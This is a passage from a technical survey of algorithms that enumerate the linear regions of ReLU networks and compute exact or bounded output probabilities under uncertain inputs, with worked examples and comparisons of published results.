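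*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that stores only the activation pattern so far and one interior point for each piece. The next neuron's value at that point shows which side of the neuron's boundary the point is on, so that side cannot be empty. One linear program then looks for a point on the other side. If there is one, the algorithm splits the piece and stores the new point with the new half.

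For the two-neuron network on the unit square, suppose the search starts at (0.1, 0.5). The first neuron's value there is −0.4, so this point lies in the half where the neuron is off, and one linear program finds a point in the other half. The second neuron needs one linear program for each half, so three in total are enough to find all four triangles. The third neuron, which switches where f = 1/2, needs four more, one for each triangle.

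The number of pieces never falls as the algorithm runs, so the algorithm solves at most one linear program per neuron for each region in the final list. Its running time is therefore proportional to the number of regions, as Drammis and colleagues also measured.

The test networks classified images of handwritten characters with 196, 441 or 784 pixels and had two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 neurons. Because the first layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs, nearly all of its activation patterns occur, so the program tests them all, dividing them among 99 worker processes. The largest runs found over a hundred million regions. Adding two neurons to each layer raised the number of regions and the running time about tenfold. For one network with 441 inputs and layers of 15 neurons, a worker needed 43 seconds per first-layer pattern on average, or about four hours for all 2¹⁵ patterns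 with 99 workers running in parallel. The time per pattern varied because the second layer splits a first-layer region into more pieces when more first-layer neurons are on.

The regions could be listed despite the 784 inputs because 30 neurons have at most 2³⁰ activation patterns in any input dimension, and a linear program can handle hundreds of variables. Integrating over the resulting regions in 784 dimensions would be harder.

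### Walking from neighbour to neighbour

*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) starts from one region and crosses its faces into neighbouring regions. The algorithm keeps a queue of patterns to process and a set of patterns already seen. For each pattern, it writes down the inequalities, one per neuron, and finds which ones form faces of the region. To test an inequality, it drops that inequality and maximises its left-hand side subject to the others. If the maximum exceeds its original limit, the inequality forms a face and another region lies across it. Otherwise the inequality is redundant.

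In the two-neuron network, the point (0.1, 0.5) has the pattern (0, 0), whose region is defined by x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. Without the first inequality, x₁ + x₂ can reach 2, at the corner (1, 1). Without the second, x₁ − x₂ can reach 1, at (1, 0). Both inequalities therefore form faces, and the walk adds the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the queue. The top triangle, (1, 0), borders (0, 0) and a new pattern, (1, 1). The bottom triangle, (0, 1), has the same two neighbours, and the right triangle, (1, 1), borders only regions already found. The queue is then empty, and the list of four regions is complete.

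The walk takes eight linear programs here, compared with three for splitting, because it tests every inequality in every region and finds each shared face from both sides. But it gives each region a list with no redundant inequalities, which reduces the computation needed for the later integration.

Crossing a face usually changes the state of one neuron, but not always. For example, if a second-layer neuron copies a first-layer neuron, with weight 1 and bias 0, both change state at the same hyperplane. Turning off only the first-layer neuron gives a pattern that never occurs, since the copy would have to be on with a value of 0. Vincent and Schwager prove that in such cases only neurons whose inequality coincides with that of the face, or holds trivially with equality, can change state, and that their new states follow from the affine maps on the far side.

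Most of the linear programs in a walk only confirm that an inequality is redundant. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, prove that for almost all weights, the regions of a network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever its width or depth. They enumerated networks with 5 inputs and four layers of 16 neurons, which had about 5 million regions on average. Each region has 64 inequalities to test, but fewer than 10 of them form faces on average. Vincent and Schwager reduce this work by first computing a box around the region, which in their tests identified up to 90 per cent of the redundant inequalities.

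Storing the set of known patterns also takes memory. Drammis and colleagues describe an older method for hyperplanes, called reverse search, that doesn't need this set. A fixed rule assigns every region except the starting one a single parent among its neighbours, and the search enters a region only from its parent. It therefore visits each region once without storing the others. They propose using it for the first layer of networks with more first-layer neurons than inputs, but did not implement it.

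A walk produces finished regions from the start, which Vincent and Schwager present as its main advantage over layer-by-layer methods. They tested networks for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs and 300 neurons. On two networks that violated a safety property, the walk found an unsafe region in 0.01 seconds, while a layer-by-layer method took 5 to 7 seconds. On two networks that satisfied the property, the walk took about twice as long as the layer-by-layer method. The advantage comes from the order of the work, so a splitting algorithm can also gain it by taking one piece through all the layers before returning to the rest.

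An incomplete list of regions still gives bounds on an output probability. The sum over the regions found so far is a lower bound because no term is negative. Adding the probability that the input lies outside those regions gives an upper bound.

### Subdividing edges

In *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, Berzins (2023) points out that methods that split whole regions repeat a lot of work. When a new boundary crosses an edge, it creates one new vertex. With d inputs, 2ᵈ⁻¹ regions share that edge, so an algorithm that processes each region separately computes the same vertex that many times, or 128 times for 8 inputs.

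Edge subdivision instead stores each vertex once, with its position and the sign (+, − or 0) of every neuron there, and each edge with its two ends. For each new neuron, the algorithm

1. evaluates the network at all vertices,
2. records the sign of the new neuron at each one,
3. finds the edges whose ends have opposite signs,
4. places a new vertex on each of these edges by linear interpolation, which is exact because the neuron's value is affine along the edge,
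5. joins the new vertices that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

In the running example, after two neurons the square has five vertices (the corners and the centre) and eight edges (the sides and the half-diagonals). The third neuron's value, f − 1/2, is 1/2 at the two right-hand corners and −1/2 at the other three vertices. It changes sign along four edges, whose midpoints are the new vertices: (1/2, 1), (3/4, 3/4), (3/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 0). Joining the new vertices that share a triangle gives the broken line found earlier. The seven regions now have nine vertices and 15 edges in total.

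The method would have failed on the first two neurons, though, because Berzins assumes that no boundary passes through an existing vertex, and their boundaries pass through the corners of the square. Almost all weights satisfy this assumption, and a small change to the biases or the square would make it hold here.

These steps are simple array operations, so they run well on a graphics processor. In theory, the running time is proportional to the number of vertices. The published program is slightly slower than that because it sorts to find matching faces. On one consumer graphics card, it handled millions of vertices and edges in seconds. For two inputs, it was on average 20 times as fast as SplineCam, a program that splits regions.

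Memory is the main limit. Berzins tested four-layer networks with 1 to 10 inputs and considers the method impractical above 8 inputs, even for small networks. With d inputs, the starting box alone has 2ᵈ corners, so Berzins suggests replacing it with a simplex, which has only d + 1. Grouping the vertices by region takes even more memory, because an interior vertex belongs to 2ᵈ regions. In a large one-layer network with 10 inputs, each region has close to 1,024 vertices on average.

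| Source | Method | Network | Size of the result | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drammis and colleagues | Layer by layer | up to 784 inputs, two layers of 15 | over 100 million regions | 99 workers, hours |
| Vincent and Schwager | Neighbour walk | 2 inputs, model of a taxiing aircraft steered by camera | 93,298 regions | desktop with two Xeon processors, 44 hours |
| Gaines and Bi | Neighbour walk | 5 inputs, four layers of 16 | about 5 million regions | 32 processors, up to 12 hours |
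| Berzins | Edge subdivision | up to 10 inputs, four layers of 10 to 40 (not all combinations) | millions of vertices and edges | one RTX 3090 graphics card, seconds |

The times are not directly comparable because the networks, machines and solvers differ. The table does show that no single number describes how large a network these algorithms can handle. Gaines and Bi could not finish enumerating the regions of a one-layer network with 8 inputs and 128 neurons, and stopped after 8 million. The formula r(128, 8) gives about 1.5 trillion regions for hyperplanes in general position.

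### Lost regions and false ones

All these programs use floating-point numbers, and a linear programming solver accepts small violations of its constraints. A region thinner than the solver's tolerance may be judged empty and left out of the list. The programs can also list patterns that have no region. For example, three boundary lines that meet at one point form six regions, but there are eight possible patterns. The inequalities of the other two patterns hold at that point if they include equality, so a test for emptiness accepts all eight. One remedy is to find the largest ball that fits inside the polytope and reject the pattern if its radius is zero.

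Duplicate inequalities are a particular problem for neighbour walks. If two neurons switch at the same hyperplane and the program tests each inequality against all the others, each of the two makes the other appear redundant, so the walk never crosses that face. Vincent and Schwager therefore remove duplicates before testing. But if two distinct boundaries are so close that the program treats them as duplicates, the walk changes both neurons at once and skips the thin region between them.

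The results of Gaines and Bi seem to contain errors of this kind, although they guard against rounding errors by moving the tested inequality outwards by a fixed amount instead of deleting it. A layer of 16 neurons with 3 inputs has exactly 697 regions for generic weights. Their table gives an average of 696.80 with a standard deviation of 0.45, as would happen if one of five networks were missing one region. With 5 inputs, the average is 6,884.87 instead of 6,885. Gaines and Bi do not discuss the discrepancy, and the most likely cause is a numerical failure.

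Berzins checked the computed vertices by evaluating the neurons that should be exactly 0 there. The largest error was about seven orders of magnitude smaller than the width of the domain. This does not directly measure how far the vertices are from their true positions.

A missing region matters less for a probability than for a count, since thin regions usually contain little probability. There is also a simple check. The integrals of the input density over all the regions, before applying the output condition, must add up to 1. If regions are missing, the total falls short by exactly their probability, apart from the error in the integrals. (Losses and double counting can cancel, so a total of 1 is not a proof.)

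### Leaving out regions that contribute nothing

If the input density is zero outside some polytope, the search can add that polytope's inequalities to every linear program and skip all regions outside it. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, but a large box contains nearly all of its probability. With five Gaussian inputs, a box that extends six standard deviations from the mean in each direction omits a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸, which one can add to the upper bound.

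A region also contributes nothing if none of its outputs lie in the output set. A neighbour walk can therefore start from an input whose output is in the set and continue only from regions that contain such inputs. Vincent and Schwager did this for a network that predicts ten steps of an oscillator with two state variables. It reduced the number of regions visited from 33,946 to 2,735 and the time on a 2013 laptop from 16 minutes to one.

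This shortcut works only if the inputs that lead to the output set form one connected piece. If they form two separate pieces, the walk finds only the one where it started, and the computed probability is too small. In the oscillator example, Vincent and Schwager could rule out separate pieces because the network was invertible with a continuous inverse. A classifier with more inputs than outputs is never invertible, so it needs a different argument or a full search.

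Berzins uses a similar idea to extract only the boundary of a set such as {f ≤ 1/2}. The method can discard an edge if its two ends have the same sign for every neuron not yet processed. In an example with two inputs, this left 228 edges instead of 2,576. For uniform inputs in the plane, the boundary is enough to compute the probability, because the area of a polygon depends only on its outline. A more complicated density may require the interior too.

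### Inequalities or vertices

Splitting and walking describe each region by inequalities, and the output condition adds a few more. Gaussian integration requires this form because each inequality bounds a linear function of the inputs, which is Gaussian when the inputs are. Integrating a polynomial density usually involves dividing the region into simplices, which requires its vertices. Edge subdivision provides these vertices, and it can treat each inequality in the output condition as another neuron. In the example above, the third neuron plays this role for f ≤ 1/2.

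Converting inequalities to vertices is easy in two or three dimensions but can take a great deal of computation in higher ones. A d-dimensional cube has 2d inequalities and 2ᵈ vertices. For 20 inputs, that is 40 inequalities and 1,048,576 vertices, and for an image with 784 pixels, it is 1,568 inequalities and about 10²³⁶ vertices. Drammis and colleagues could list the regions of a network with 784 inputs, but triangulating those regions by listing their vertices would be infeasible.

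## Small classifiers with uncertain measurements

Vertices are easy to compute when only a few inputs are random, which is often true even for networks with many inputs. For example, a wine classifier may take 13 chemical measurements of each sample. If the laboratory loses two of them, the other 11 are still known, so only two inputs are random.

The known inputs change only the first layer's bias vector, so the computation needs just the regions on a slice of the input space. This slice has one, two or three dimensions in the experiments below.

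Kofnov and colleagues tested a network with ten inputs, one of them uncertain, and hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. The layer-by-layer bound is 33 · 17 · 9 = 5,049 intervals on the line along which the uncertain input varies, and the estimate for random weights is about 56. If all ten inputs varied, the first layer alone could create up to 107,594,213 regions. But the enumeration must be repeated for every row of the dataset, because each row has different known values and therefore its own line.

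Public datasets rarely include a distribution for an uncertain value. In *Piecewise Linear Transformation*, Krapf, Hagn and colleagues (2024) constructed such distributions for 13 datasets. They chose the features that matter most for the prediction, marked each value of these features as uncertain with a fixed probability of 25 or 50 per cent, and treated the marked values as missing. They then generated a set of plausible replacements with multiple imputation by chained equations, a standard statistical method. Finally, they placed a small Gaussian bump on every replacement and added the bumps to get a joint density for the row's uncertain inputs.

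### The density of the output

Piecewise Linear Transformation computes the density of the output instead of the probability of one output set. With Aⱼ and cⱼ for the affine map on the region Rⱼ, the density at an output y is

q(y) = Σⱼ 1/|det Ãⱼ| · ∫ p(x) dx,

where the j-th integral runs over the inputs x in Rⱼ with Aⱼx + cⱼ = y, and the sum includes only regions that have such inputs.

The kernel of Aⱼ consists of the directions in which the input can move without changing the output. The matrix Ãⱼ is Aⱼ restricted to the directions perpendicular to the kernel. If Aⱼ is invertible, the kernel contains only zero, a single input leads to y, and the term is the density at that input divided by |det Aⱼ|. If there are more inputs than outputs, a whole line or plane of inputs leads to y, and the integral adds up the density along it. For a network with a single output, |det Ãⱼ| is the length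 of the gradient. (The theorem as printed omits the absolute value and defines the integral by the dimension of the whole region, but the proof integrates over the kernel, as here.)

In the two-neuron example with uniform inputs on the unit square, each triangle's contribution to the density at an output t between 0 and 1 is the length of the segment where f = t divided by the length of the gradient. On the top triangle, f = x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the gradient has length √2. The segment has length √2 (1 − t)/2, which gives a contribution of (1 − t)/2. The bottom triangle contributes the same amount. On the right triangle, f = 2x₁ − 1, so the gradient has length 2. The segment has length t, which gives a contribution of t/2. The total is 1 − t/2, the same density found earlier by differentiating the distribution function.

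The remaining probability is the atom at 0, which comes from the left triangle. To include atoms and other flattened images, Krapf and colleagues define a separate density on each region's image, measured in that image's own dimension. The density is per unit area for a two-dimensional image and per unit length for a segment, and for a point it is the probability itself.

All of these cases occur if the same two neurons are the outputs, so that the network returns the pair

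(u, v) = (ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), ReLU(x₁ − x₂)).

The right triangle maps onto the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with density 1/2 per unit of area. The top triangle collapses onto the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), with density (1 − u)/2 per unit of length, and the bottom triangle collapses onto the corresponding segment of the v-axis. The left triangle collapses to an atom at the origin. Each of the four images has probability 1/4, but only the right triangle's image has a density per unit of area.

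The formula accounts for the dependence between neurons because it uses the joint density of the inputs throughout. Many faster methods assume that the neurons in a layer are independent, even though these neurons all depend on the same few inputs.

### A grid of small simplices

The integral in the formula has no closed form for an arbitrary density, so Krapf and colleagues approximate the density by one that is constant on each of many small simplices. They divide each region into simplices, then cut each simplex into bᵈ smaller ones of equal volume, where d is the number of uncertain inputs and b is a whole number large enough to make every edge shorter than a chosen length. The constant on each small simplex is the average of the true density at its corners.

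With this approximation, the program can find the output density at one point y. It multiplies the constant for each small simplex by the volume of the inputs in it that lead to y, divides by |det Ãⱼ|, and adds the results. To build a histogram of the whole distribution, it divides the output space into equal boxes, or bins. It then sends the centre of every small simplex through the network and assigns the simplex's entire probability to the bin where the centre lands.

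In the two-neuron example with uniform inputs, taking b = 2 cuts each of the four triangles into four. The centres of the 16 small triangles have only five different outputs:

| Output at the centre | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4/16 | 4/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 2/16 |

Adding the probabilities up to 1/2 gives 11/16 (0.6875), which is exact because the cuts happen to follow the line f = 1/2. Adding them up to 0.4 gives the same value, but the true probability is 0.61. A finer grid would reduce this error.

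Krapf and colleagues prove that the error approaches zero as the simplices and bins shrink. As one step, they show that the error in the output density, before binning, never exceeds the error in the input density. The network can map errors of opposite sign to the same output, where they cancel, but it cannot create new ones. Kofnov and colleagues object that a user still cannot tell when a grid is fine enough, because the true distribution is unknown.

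### Distances to a sampled reference

To test the method, Krapf and colleagues estimated the true output distribution by Monte Carlo simulation, passing random inputs through the network and recording the outputs. They doubled the number of samples until two successive distributions hardly differed. They then compared each method's output density with this reference using the L1 distance, which is the integral of the absolute difference between the two densities. It is 0 for identical densities and 2 for densities that do not overlap. Half of it is the largest error in the probability of any set of outputs.

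The table gives this distance for six of the 13 datasets, with 50 per cent of the selected values uncertain. The active subspace method replaces the network with a simpler function of a few combinations of inputs and samples from that function. The unscented transform estimates a mean and a variance from a few systematically chosen inputs. The method in the last column treats every neuron's output as an independent Gaussian variable.

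| Dataset | Piecewise Linear Transformation | Active subspace | Unscented transform | Independent Gaussians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.012 | 0.235 | 0.415 | 0.522 |
| Iris | 0.029 | 0.380 | 0.999 | 1.856 |
| Wine | 0.043 | 0.801 | 1.696 | 1.736 |
| Vehicle | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.718 | 0.888 |
| Breast | 0.230 | 0.281 | 22.927 | 1.632 |
| California | 0.304 | 0.415 | 0.750 | 0.836 |

Piecewise Linear Transformation has the smallest distance in all 26 comparisons (13 datasets, each with 25 and 50 per cent uncertain values). For Iris, a distance of 0.029 means that no output probability is wrong by more than about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 19 points for the next-best method. The advantage is very small on the Breast data. On the California data, the distance is 0.304, so errors could be as large as 15 points, which is a lot for a method designed to be exact.

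The value of 22.927 cannot be a correct distance between two probability densities, because the maximum is 2. The unscented transform most likely produced a Gaussian much narrower than a bin, so its heights at the evaluation points, multiplied by the bin width, added up to far more than 1. This makes the number unusable for comparing the methods.

Ordinary sampling serves as the reference, so it is not one of the competitors. The comparison shows that the method is more accurate than three quick approximations, but not whether it is more accurate than random sampling given the same computing time.

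### Exact integration of a polynomial density

Kofnov and colleagues compute the distribution function, P(f(X) ≤ t), and avoid the constant approximation where they can. They enumerate the regions with Berzins's edge subdivision algorithm, cut them, divide them into simplices, and integrate a polynomial density over each simplex.

They use the Delaunay triangulation to divide regions into simplices. In the plane, this is the triangulation in which the circle through the corners of any triangle has no other corner inside it. It avoids needlessly thin triangles, although any other triangulation would give the same sum. In the two-neuron example, the part of the top triangle where f ≤ 1/2 is a quadrilateral with corners (1/2, 1/2), (0, 1), (1/2, 1) and (3/4, 3/4). The Delaunay triangulation cuts it along the vertical line from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/2, 1) into two triangles with areas 1/8 and 1/16,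 which add up to the 3/16 found earlier.

The integration rule comes from a formula that Jean Lasserre published in 2021. Let the simplex have the corners v₀, v₁, …, v_d, and write each of its points as

x = v₀ + y₁(v₁ − v₀) + … + y_d(v_d − v₀),

where the numbers yᵢ are non-negative and add up to at most 1. In these coordinates the density is a polynomial g(y) of some degree m. Collect its terms by degree, so that g = g₀ + g₁ + … + g_m. In each gₖ, multiply every term that contains y₁^α₁ ⋯ y_d^α_d by the factorials α₁! ⋯ α_d!, and call the result ĝₖ. Then

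∫ p(x) dx = volume · (g₀ + ĝ₁(ξ₁) + ĝ₂(ξ₂) + … + ĝ_m(ξ_m)),

where every coordinate of the point ξₖ equals ((d + 1)(d + 2)⋯(d + k))^(−1/k). The integral of a polynomial of degree m therefore takes m evaluations, however many terms the polynomial has. For k = 1 the coordinates are all 1/(d + 1), which is the centroid, so the formula reduces to the centroid rule when the density is linear.

Suppose that x₁ in the two-neuron example has the density 6x₁(1 − x₁), which peaks in the middle of [0, 1], while x₂ remains uniform. The left triangle has corners v₀ = (0, 0), v₁ = (0, 1) and v₂ = (1/2, 1/2), so x₁ = y₂/2 and the density becomes

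g(y) = 3y₂ − (3/2)y₂².

The first term stays the same, so ĝ₁ = 3y₂, and its value at the centroid (1/3, 1/3) is 1. The second term gains a factor of 2! = 2, so ĝ₂ = −3y₂². The coordinates of ξ₂ are 1/√12, which gives −3/12 = −1/4. The sum is 3/4, and multiplying by the area of 1/4 gives 3/16. Direct integration confirms this:

∫ 6x₁(1 − x₁)(1 − 2x₁) dx₁ = 3/16, for x₁ from 0 to 1/2.

The set where f ≤ 1/2 consists of six triangles, whose probabilities are as follows.

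| Part of the square | Triangles | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 48/256 |
| Top | 2 | 40/256 + 23/256 |
| Bottom | 2 | 40/256 + 23/256 |
| Right | 1 | 21/256 |
| Sum | 6 | 195/256 |

The exact probability is 195/256, or about 0.762. It is higher than the 11/16 for uniform inputs because the output is large only when x₁ is large, and this density makes large x₁ less likely.

The constant approximation underestimates the probability for the same left triangle. The density at the three corners is 0, 0 and 3/2, so the average is 1/2 and the estimated probability is 1/8 instead of 3/16. After cutting the triangle into four, the estimate is 11/64 instead of 12/64. The errors do not cancel across the square, and the approximate density has a total probability of 1/2 before any cutting and 7/8 after the first round, instead of 1. A program must therefore use a much finer grid or rescale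 the total.

### Two uncertain flower measurements

Kofnov and colleagues tried the exact method on the Iris data, which contain measurements of flowers from three species. Their network takes sepal length and width as inputs, both rescaled to [0, 1]. It has three hidden layers of 12 ReLU neurons each and one output score for each species. As calculated earlier, this architecture has at most 493,039 regions and typically about 648 at random weights.

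They gave the length a Beta distribution with parameters (2, 2) and the width one with parameters (3, 2). These have the densities 6x₁(1 − x₁) and 12x₂²(1 − x₂). If the inputs are independent, the joint density is

p(x) = 72 x₁(1 − x₁) x₂²(1 − x₂),

a single polynomial of degree five on the whole square. The exact method therefore needs no approximation, and the density creates no extra boundaries.

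They computed the distribution function of the first score at 100 values of t and compared it with an estimate from 100,000 random samples. The two curves coincide on their plot. The standard error of a probability estimated from 100,000 samples is at most 0.0016, so the check would reveal a serious mistake in the integration but not the loss of a few thin regions.

Differences between neighbouring values of the distribution function give an approximate density. This density matched a histogram of the samples more closely than a kernel density estimate did. Kernel density estimation smooths the samples, which blurs the sharp corners in the output density of a piecewise linear function.

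How often the network chooses a species depends on all three scores, so the distribution of that species' score alone does not determine it. One would compute this probability by integrating over the same regions, but only where that species' score is the highest. This would require less computation than the curve, since a curve with 100 points needs a new cut for each value of t. For each t, only the regions that contain outputs on both sides of t need cutting, and the others count in full or not at all.

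### Bounding curved activation functions

Many networks use smooth functions such as tanh instead of the ReLU and have no linear regions. Kofnov and colleagues enclose such a network between two ReLU networks and apply the exact method to both. They assume that each activation function is continuous, monotonic and piecewise twice continuously differentiable. The last condition means that the function's domain divides into finitely many intervals, on each of which the second derivative exists and is continuous. The ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid meet these conditions. The method also extends to convolutional networks.

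Kofnov and colleagues explain in their slides that they build the bounds from chords and tangents. Where a function bends downwards, a chord between two points of its graph lies below the graph and a tangent lies above it. Where the function bends upwards, the chord lies above the graph and the tangent below it. On each interval they use two chords that meet on the graph at the midpoint, and the tangents at the two ends, each drawn up to the point where they cross.

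On the interval from 0 to 2, tanh bends downwards, so its tangents lie above it and the lower of any two is an upper bound. The tangent at 0 is τ, and the tangent at 2 is approximately 0.823 + 0.071τ. The bound's error is largest where they cross, at τ = 0.885, where it exceeds tanh by 0.18. Splitting the interval at 1 and adding a tangent there reduces the largest error to 0.06.

A continuous function made of straight pieces is a sum of ReLUs, one for each change of slope. The first upper bound is

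ReLU(τ) − 0.929 ReLU(τ − 0.885)

for τ between 0 and 2. Each tanh neuron therefore becomes a small group of ReLU neurons.

The program then propagates the bounds through the layers. It assumes that activation functions never decrease, so that an upper bound on the input gives an upper bound on the output. A negative weight reverses the order, so the program then computes the upper bound from the earlier neuron's lower bound. Functions that are not monotonic have to be rewritten using monotonic ones. For example, x² equals the square of |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and squaring is monotonic for non-negative numbers. Products can then be written in terms of squares, since x₁x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²)/2.

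If L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for every input x, then U(x) ≤ t implies f(x) ≤ t, which implies L(x) ≤ t. Hence

P(U(X) ≤ t) ≤ P(f(X) ≤ t) ≤ P(L(X) ≤ t).

The upper network gives the lower bound on the probability, and the lower network gives the upper bound. When the density is a piecewise polynomial, both bounds are exact sums over linear regions, so the true probability must lie between them.

For the Iris example, Kofnov and colleagues trained a second network with the same layers but tanh activations. With ten segments for each convex or concave part of tanh, the original network and its two bounds were nearly indistinguishable on a plot. With five segments, a gap was visible.

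The number of regions grows quickly as the segments get finer. Using ten segments on each side of tanh's inflection point gives 19 breakpoints per neuron. Twelve such neurons produce 12 families of 19 parallel lines, which can divide the square into as many as 24,055 regions, compared with at most 79 for twelve ReLU neurons. The 24,055 figure covers only the first layer and only one of the two bounds for each neuron.

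### Bounding other densities

Gaussian mixtures and most other densities are not polynomials, so Kofnov and colleagues bound them from below and above by simple functions on small simplices. They integrate the lower bound on the density over the region where U(x) ≤ t, and the upper bound over the region where L(x) ≤ t. The true probability lies between the two integrals, and they cap the upper one at 1.

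The density 6x₁(1 − x₁) does not need these bounds, but it shows how they behave. On the left triangle it ranges from 0 to 3/2, so constant bounds place the triangle's probability between 0 and 0.375. Cutting the triangle into four and bounding the density on each part narrows the interval to between 0.070 and 0.305. The true value of 0.1875 lies inside both intervals. The average over the corners, which had already reached 0.172, is much more accurate than these bounds but comes with no guarantee. The slides also describe bounds that are linear on each simplex, which approach a smooth density faster than constant bounds do.

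In the same work, Kofnov and colleagues prove a general theorem for any continuous function on a box whose inputs have a continuous density. ReLU networks can bound the distribution function of the output from above and below, as closely as desired wherever it has no jump. The theorem does not limit the number of neurons needed, so the bounds may take too long to compute. The researchers leave faster algorithms for larger networks to future work.

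### Estimates outside the guaranteed bounds

Kofnov and colleagues applied their bounds to the Iris and Wine networks of Krapf and colleagues, using the same test sets and Gaussian mixtures, and to their own network for the Diabetes data. For Diabetes, they added Gaussian noise to one randomly chosen feature of each of the 73 test rows. They then checked whether two estimates of the distribution function, one from Piecewise Linear Transformation and one from 100 million random samples, stayed within the bounds.

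The table shows 8 of their 12 results. The width is the average distance between the upper and lower bounds. The next two columns give the average number of grid points at which an estimate fell outside the bounds, with the median in brackets.

| Dataset and uncertain share | Uncertain inputs | Width | Samples outside | Piecewise Linear Transformation outside | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
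| Diabetes | 1 | 0.013 | 7 (7) | 18 (19) | 20 |
| Iris, 25% | 1 | 0.010 | 1,093 (1,080) | 1,604 (2,148) | 8,000 |
| Iris, 50% | 1 | 0.055 | 305 (30) | 500 (4) | 8,000 |
| Iris, 50% | 2 | 0.047 | 980 (1,016) | 1,312 (2,031) | 8,000 |
| Iris, 50% | 3 | 0.069 | 779 (599) | 1,150 (1,000) | 8,000 |
| Wine, 25% | 3 | 0.00008 | 1,324 (1,324) | 2,516 (2,516) | 8,000 |
| Wine, 50% | 1 | 0.076 | 757 (273) | 1,027 (45) | 8,000 |
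| Wine, 50% | 3 | 0.066 | 550 (128) | 797 (40) | 8,000 |

For Iris with 25 per cent uncertain values and one uncertain input, the estimate from Krapf and colleagues is outside the bounds at a fifth of the grid points. For Diabetes, it is outside at 18 of 20. These results appear at first to contradict the small distances that they report.

However, the count treats an estimate that falls outside the bounds by one billionth the same as one that falls outside by one tenth. By a standard inequality for sampled distribution functions, the whole curve estimated from 100 million random samples lies within 0.0002 of the true one with a probability above 99.9 per cent. If the bounds are correct and the samples come from the same distribution, nearly all of the misses are smaller than 0.0002. They happen where the interval between the bounds is very narrow or the true value lies close to its edge.

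Narrow intervals are common where the distribution function is flat. Few or no inputs produce outputs there, so small errors in the density or the network hardly change the probability, and the two bounds almost meet. If the true value is 0.999, an estimate from 100 million samples has a standard error of about 0.000003, so it will usually fall outside bounds that are only 0.000001 apart. Since no samples land in the flat stretch, the estimated curve is flat too, and the same error recurs at every grid point. One harmless deviation can therefore add a thousand or more to the count. Rounding errors in computing bounds this close together could also matter.

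Kofnov and colleagues cite the flat stretches and numerical inaccuracy as reasons for the high counts. They add that a coarse grid puts Piecewise Linear Transformation at a disadvantage where the density changes rapidly. This probably explains part of the Diabetes result, which used 20 grid points.

The misses of Piecewise Linear Transformation may be more serious than those of the samples. For Iris with 25 per cent uncertain values, its L1 distance of 0.023 allows errors of up to 0.0115 in the distribution function, which is about the average width of the bounds. A total probability slightly different from 1 would also shift the curve along an entire flat stretch. Sampling has fewer misses on average in all 12 results, but Piecewise Linear Transformation has the lower median in three of them, all with 50 per cent uncertain values. In these three, a minority of rows with thousands of misses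 raises the average.

Both sets of results can therefore be correct, because an estimate can be close to the true curve almost everywhere and still lie outside very tight bounds at many points. For a typical threshold, 100 million samples give a more precise estimate of the probability than an interval of width 0.05 does, but only the interval guarantees a limit on the error.

For data like these, the choice of input density probably matters more than either method's error. Kofnov and colleagues built the Gaussian mixtures for Iris and Wine from 50 imputed values per row. If about half of the plausible imputed values lead to one species and half to another, the share of 50 random draws that lead to the first species has a standard error of 0.07. This is 350 times the likely error of the sampled curve, and computing the output distribution more exactly does not reduce it.

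## Gaussian inputs and the probability of each activation pattern

A Gaussian density is not a polynomial, so the exact integration rule for simplices does not apply to it. But every affine function of a Gaussian vector is also Gaussian. Chaudhari and Moura use this to replace the integral over a region with the probability that a set of Gaussian variables has particular signs. Their analysis covers any input distribution that is a mixture of Gaussians.

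### From regions to signs

Fix an activation pattern. The recursion for the affine maps then gives hₗ = Cₗx + dₗ for every hidden layer. Stack these equations into one, h = Cx + d, with one row for each hidden neuron. The input lies in the region of the pattern exactly when every coordinate of h has the sign that the pattern prescribes. (Outside the region, h is still a well-defined vector, but it no longer equals the values in the network.)

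If X is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then h is Gaussian with mean Cμ + d and covariance matrix CΣCᵀ. The vectors with a given list of signs form an orthant (a quadrant in two dimensions), so the probability of the pattern is an orthant probability. For a mixture of Gaussians, it is the average of the orthant probabilities for the components, weighted by the mixture's weights.

If the output set is My ≤ s, we include the output condition by appending each row of s − M(Aⱼx + cⱼ) to h as another coordinate that must be nonnegative. Every term of the sum over regions is then an orthant probability.

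In the two-neuron network, let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables instead of uniform ones. The neurons compute h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, which have means −1 and 0 and variance 2 each. Their covariance is 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0, so they are independent. The first neuron is on with probability 1 − Φ(1/√2) = 0.240, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, and the second is on with probability 1/2. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, 0) therefore have probability 0.120 each, and (0, 1) and (0, 0) have probability 0.380 each.

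### Genz's integral over a cube

Hidden neurons are usually correlated, so the probability of an activation pattern is usually not the product of the individual neurons' probabilities. The standard method for correlated neurons, published by Alan Genz in 1992, writes h as its mean plus a lower triangular matrix times a vector z of independent standard normal variables. The first inequality then involves only z₁, the second only z₁ and z₂, and so on. Once the earlier variables are fixed, each inequality limits the next variable to an interval, and Φ gives the probability of that interval directly.

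Suppose that two neurons have the values x₁ and x₁ + x₂. For both to be on, x₁ must be positive, which has probability 1/2, and x₂ must exceed −x₁, which for a given x₁ has probability Φ(x₁). Genz's method replaces x₁ by a number w between 0 and 1 through Φ(x₁) = 1/2 + w/2, which makes w uniform when x₁ is a positive normal variable. The probability becomes

∫ 1/2 · (1/2 + w/2) dw = 3/8, for w from 0 to 1.

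Geometry confirms this, since the region is a wedge of 135 degrees out of 360.

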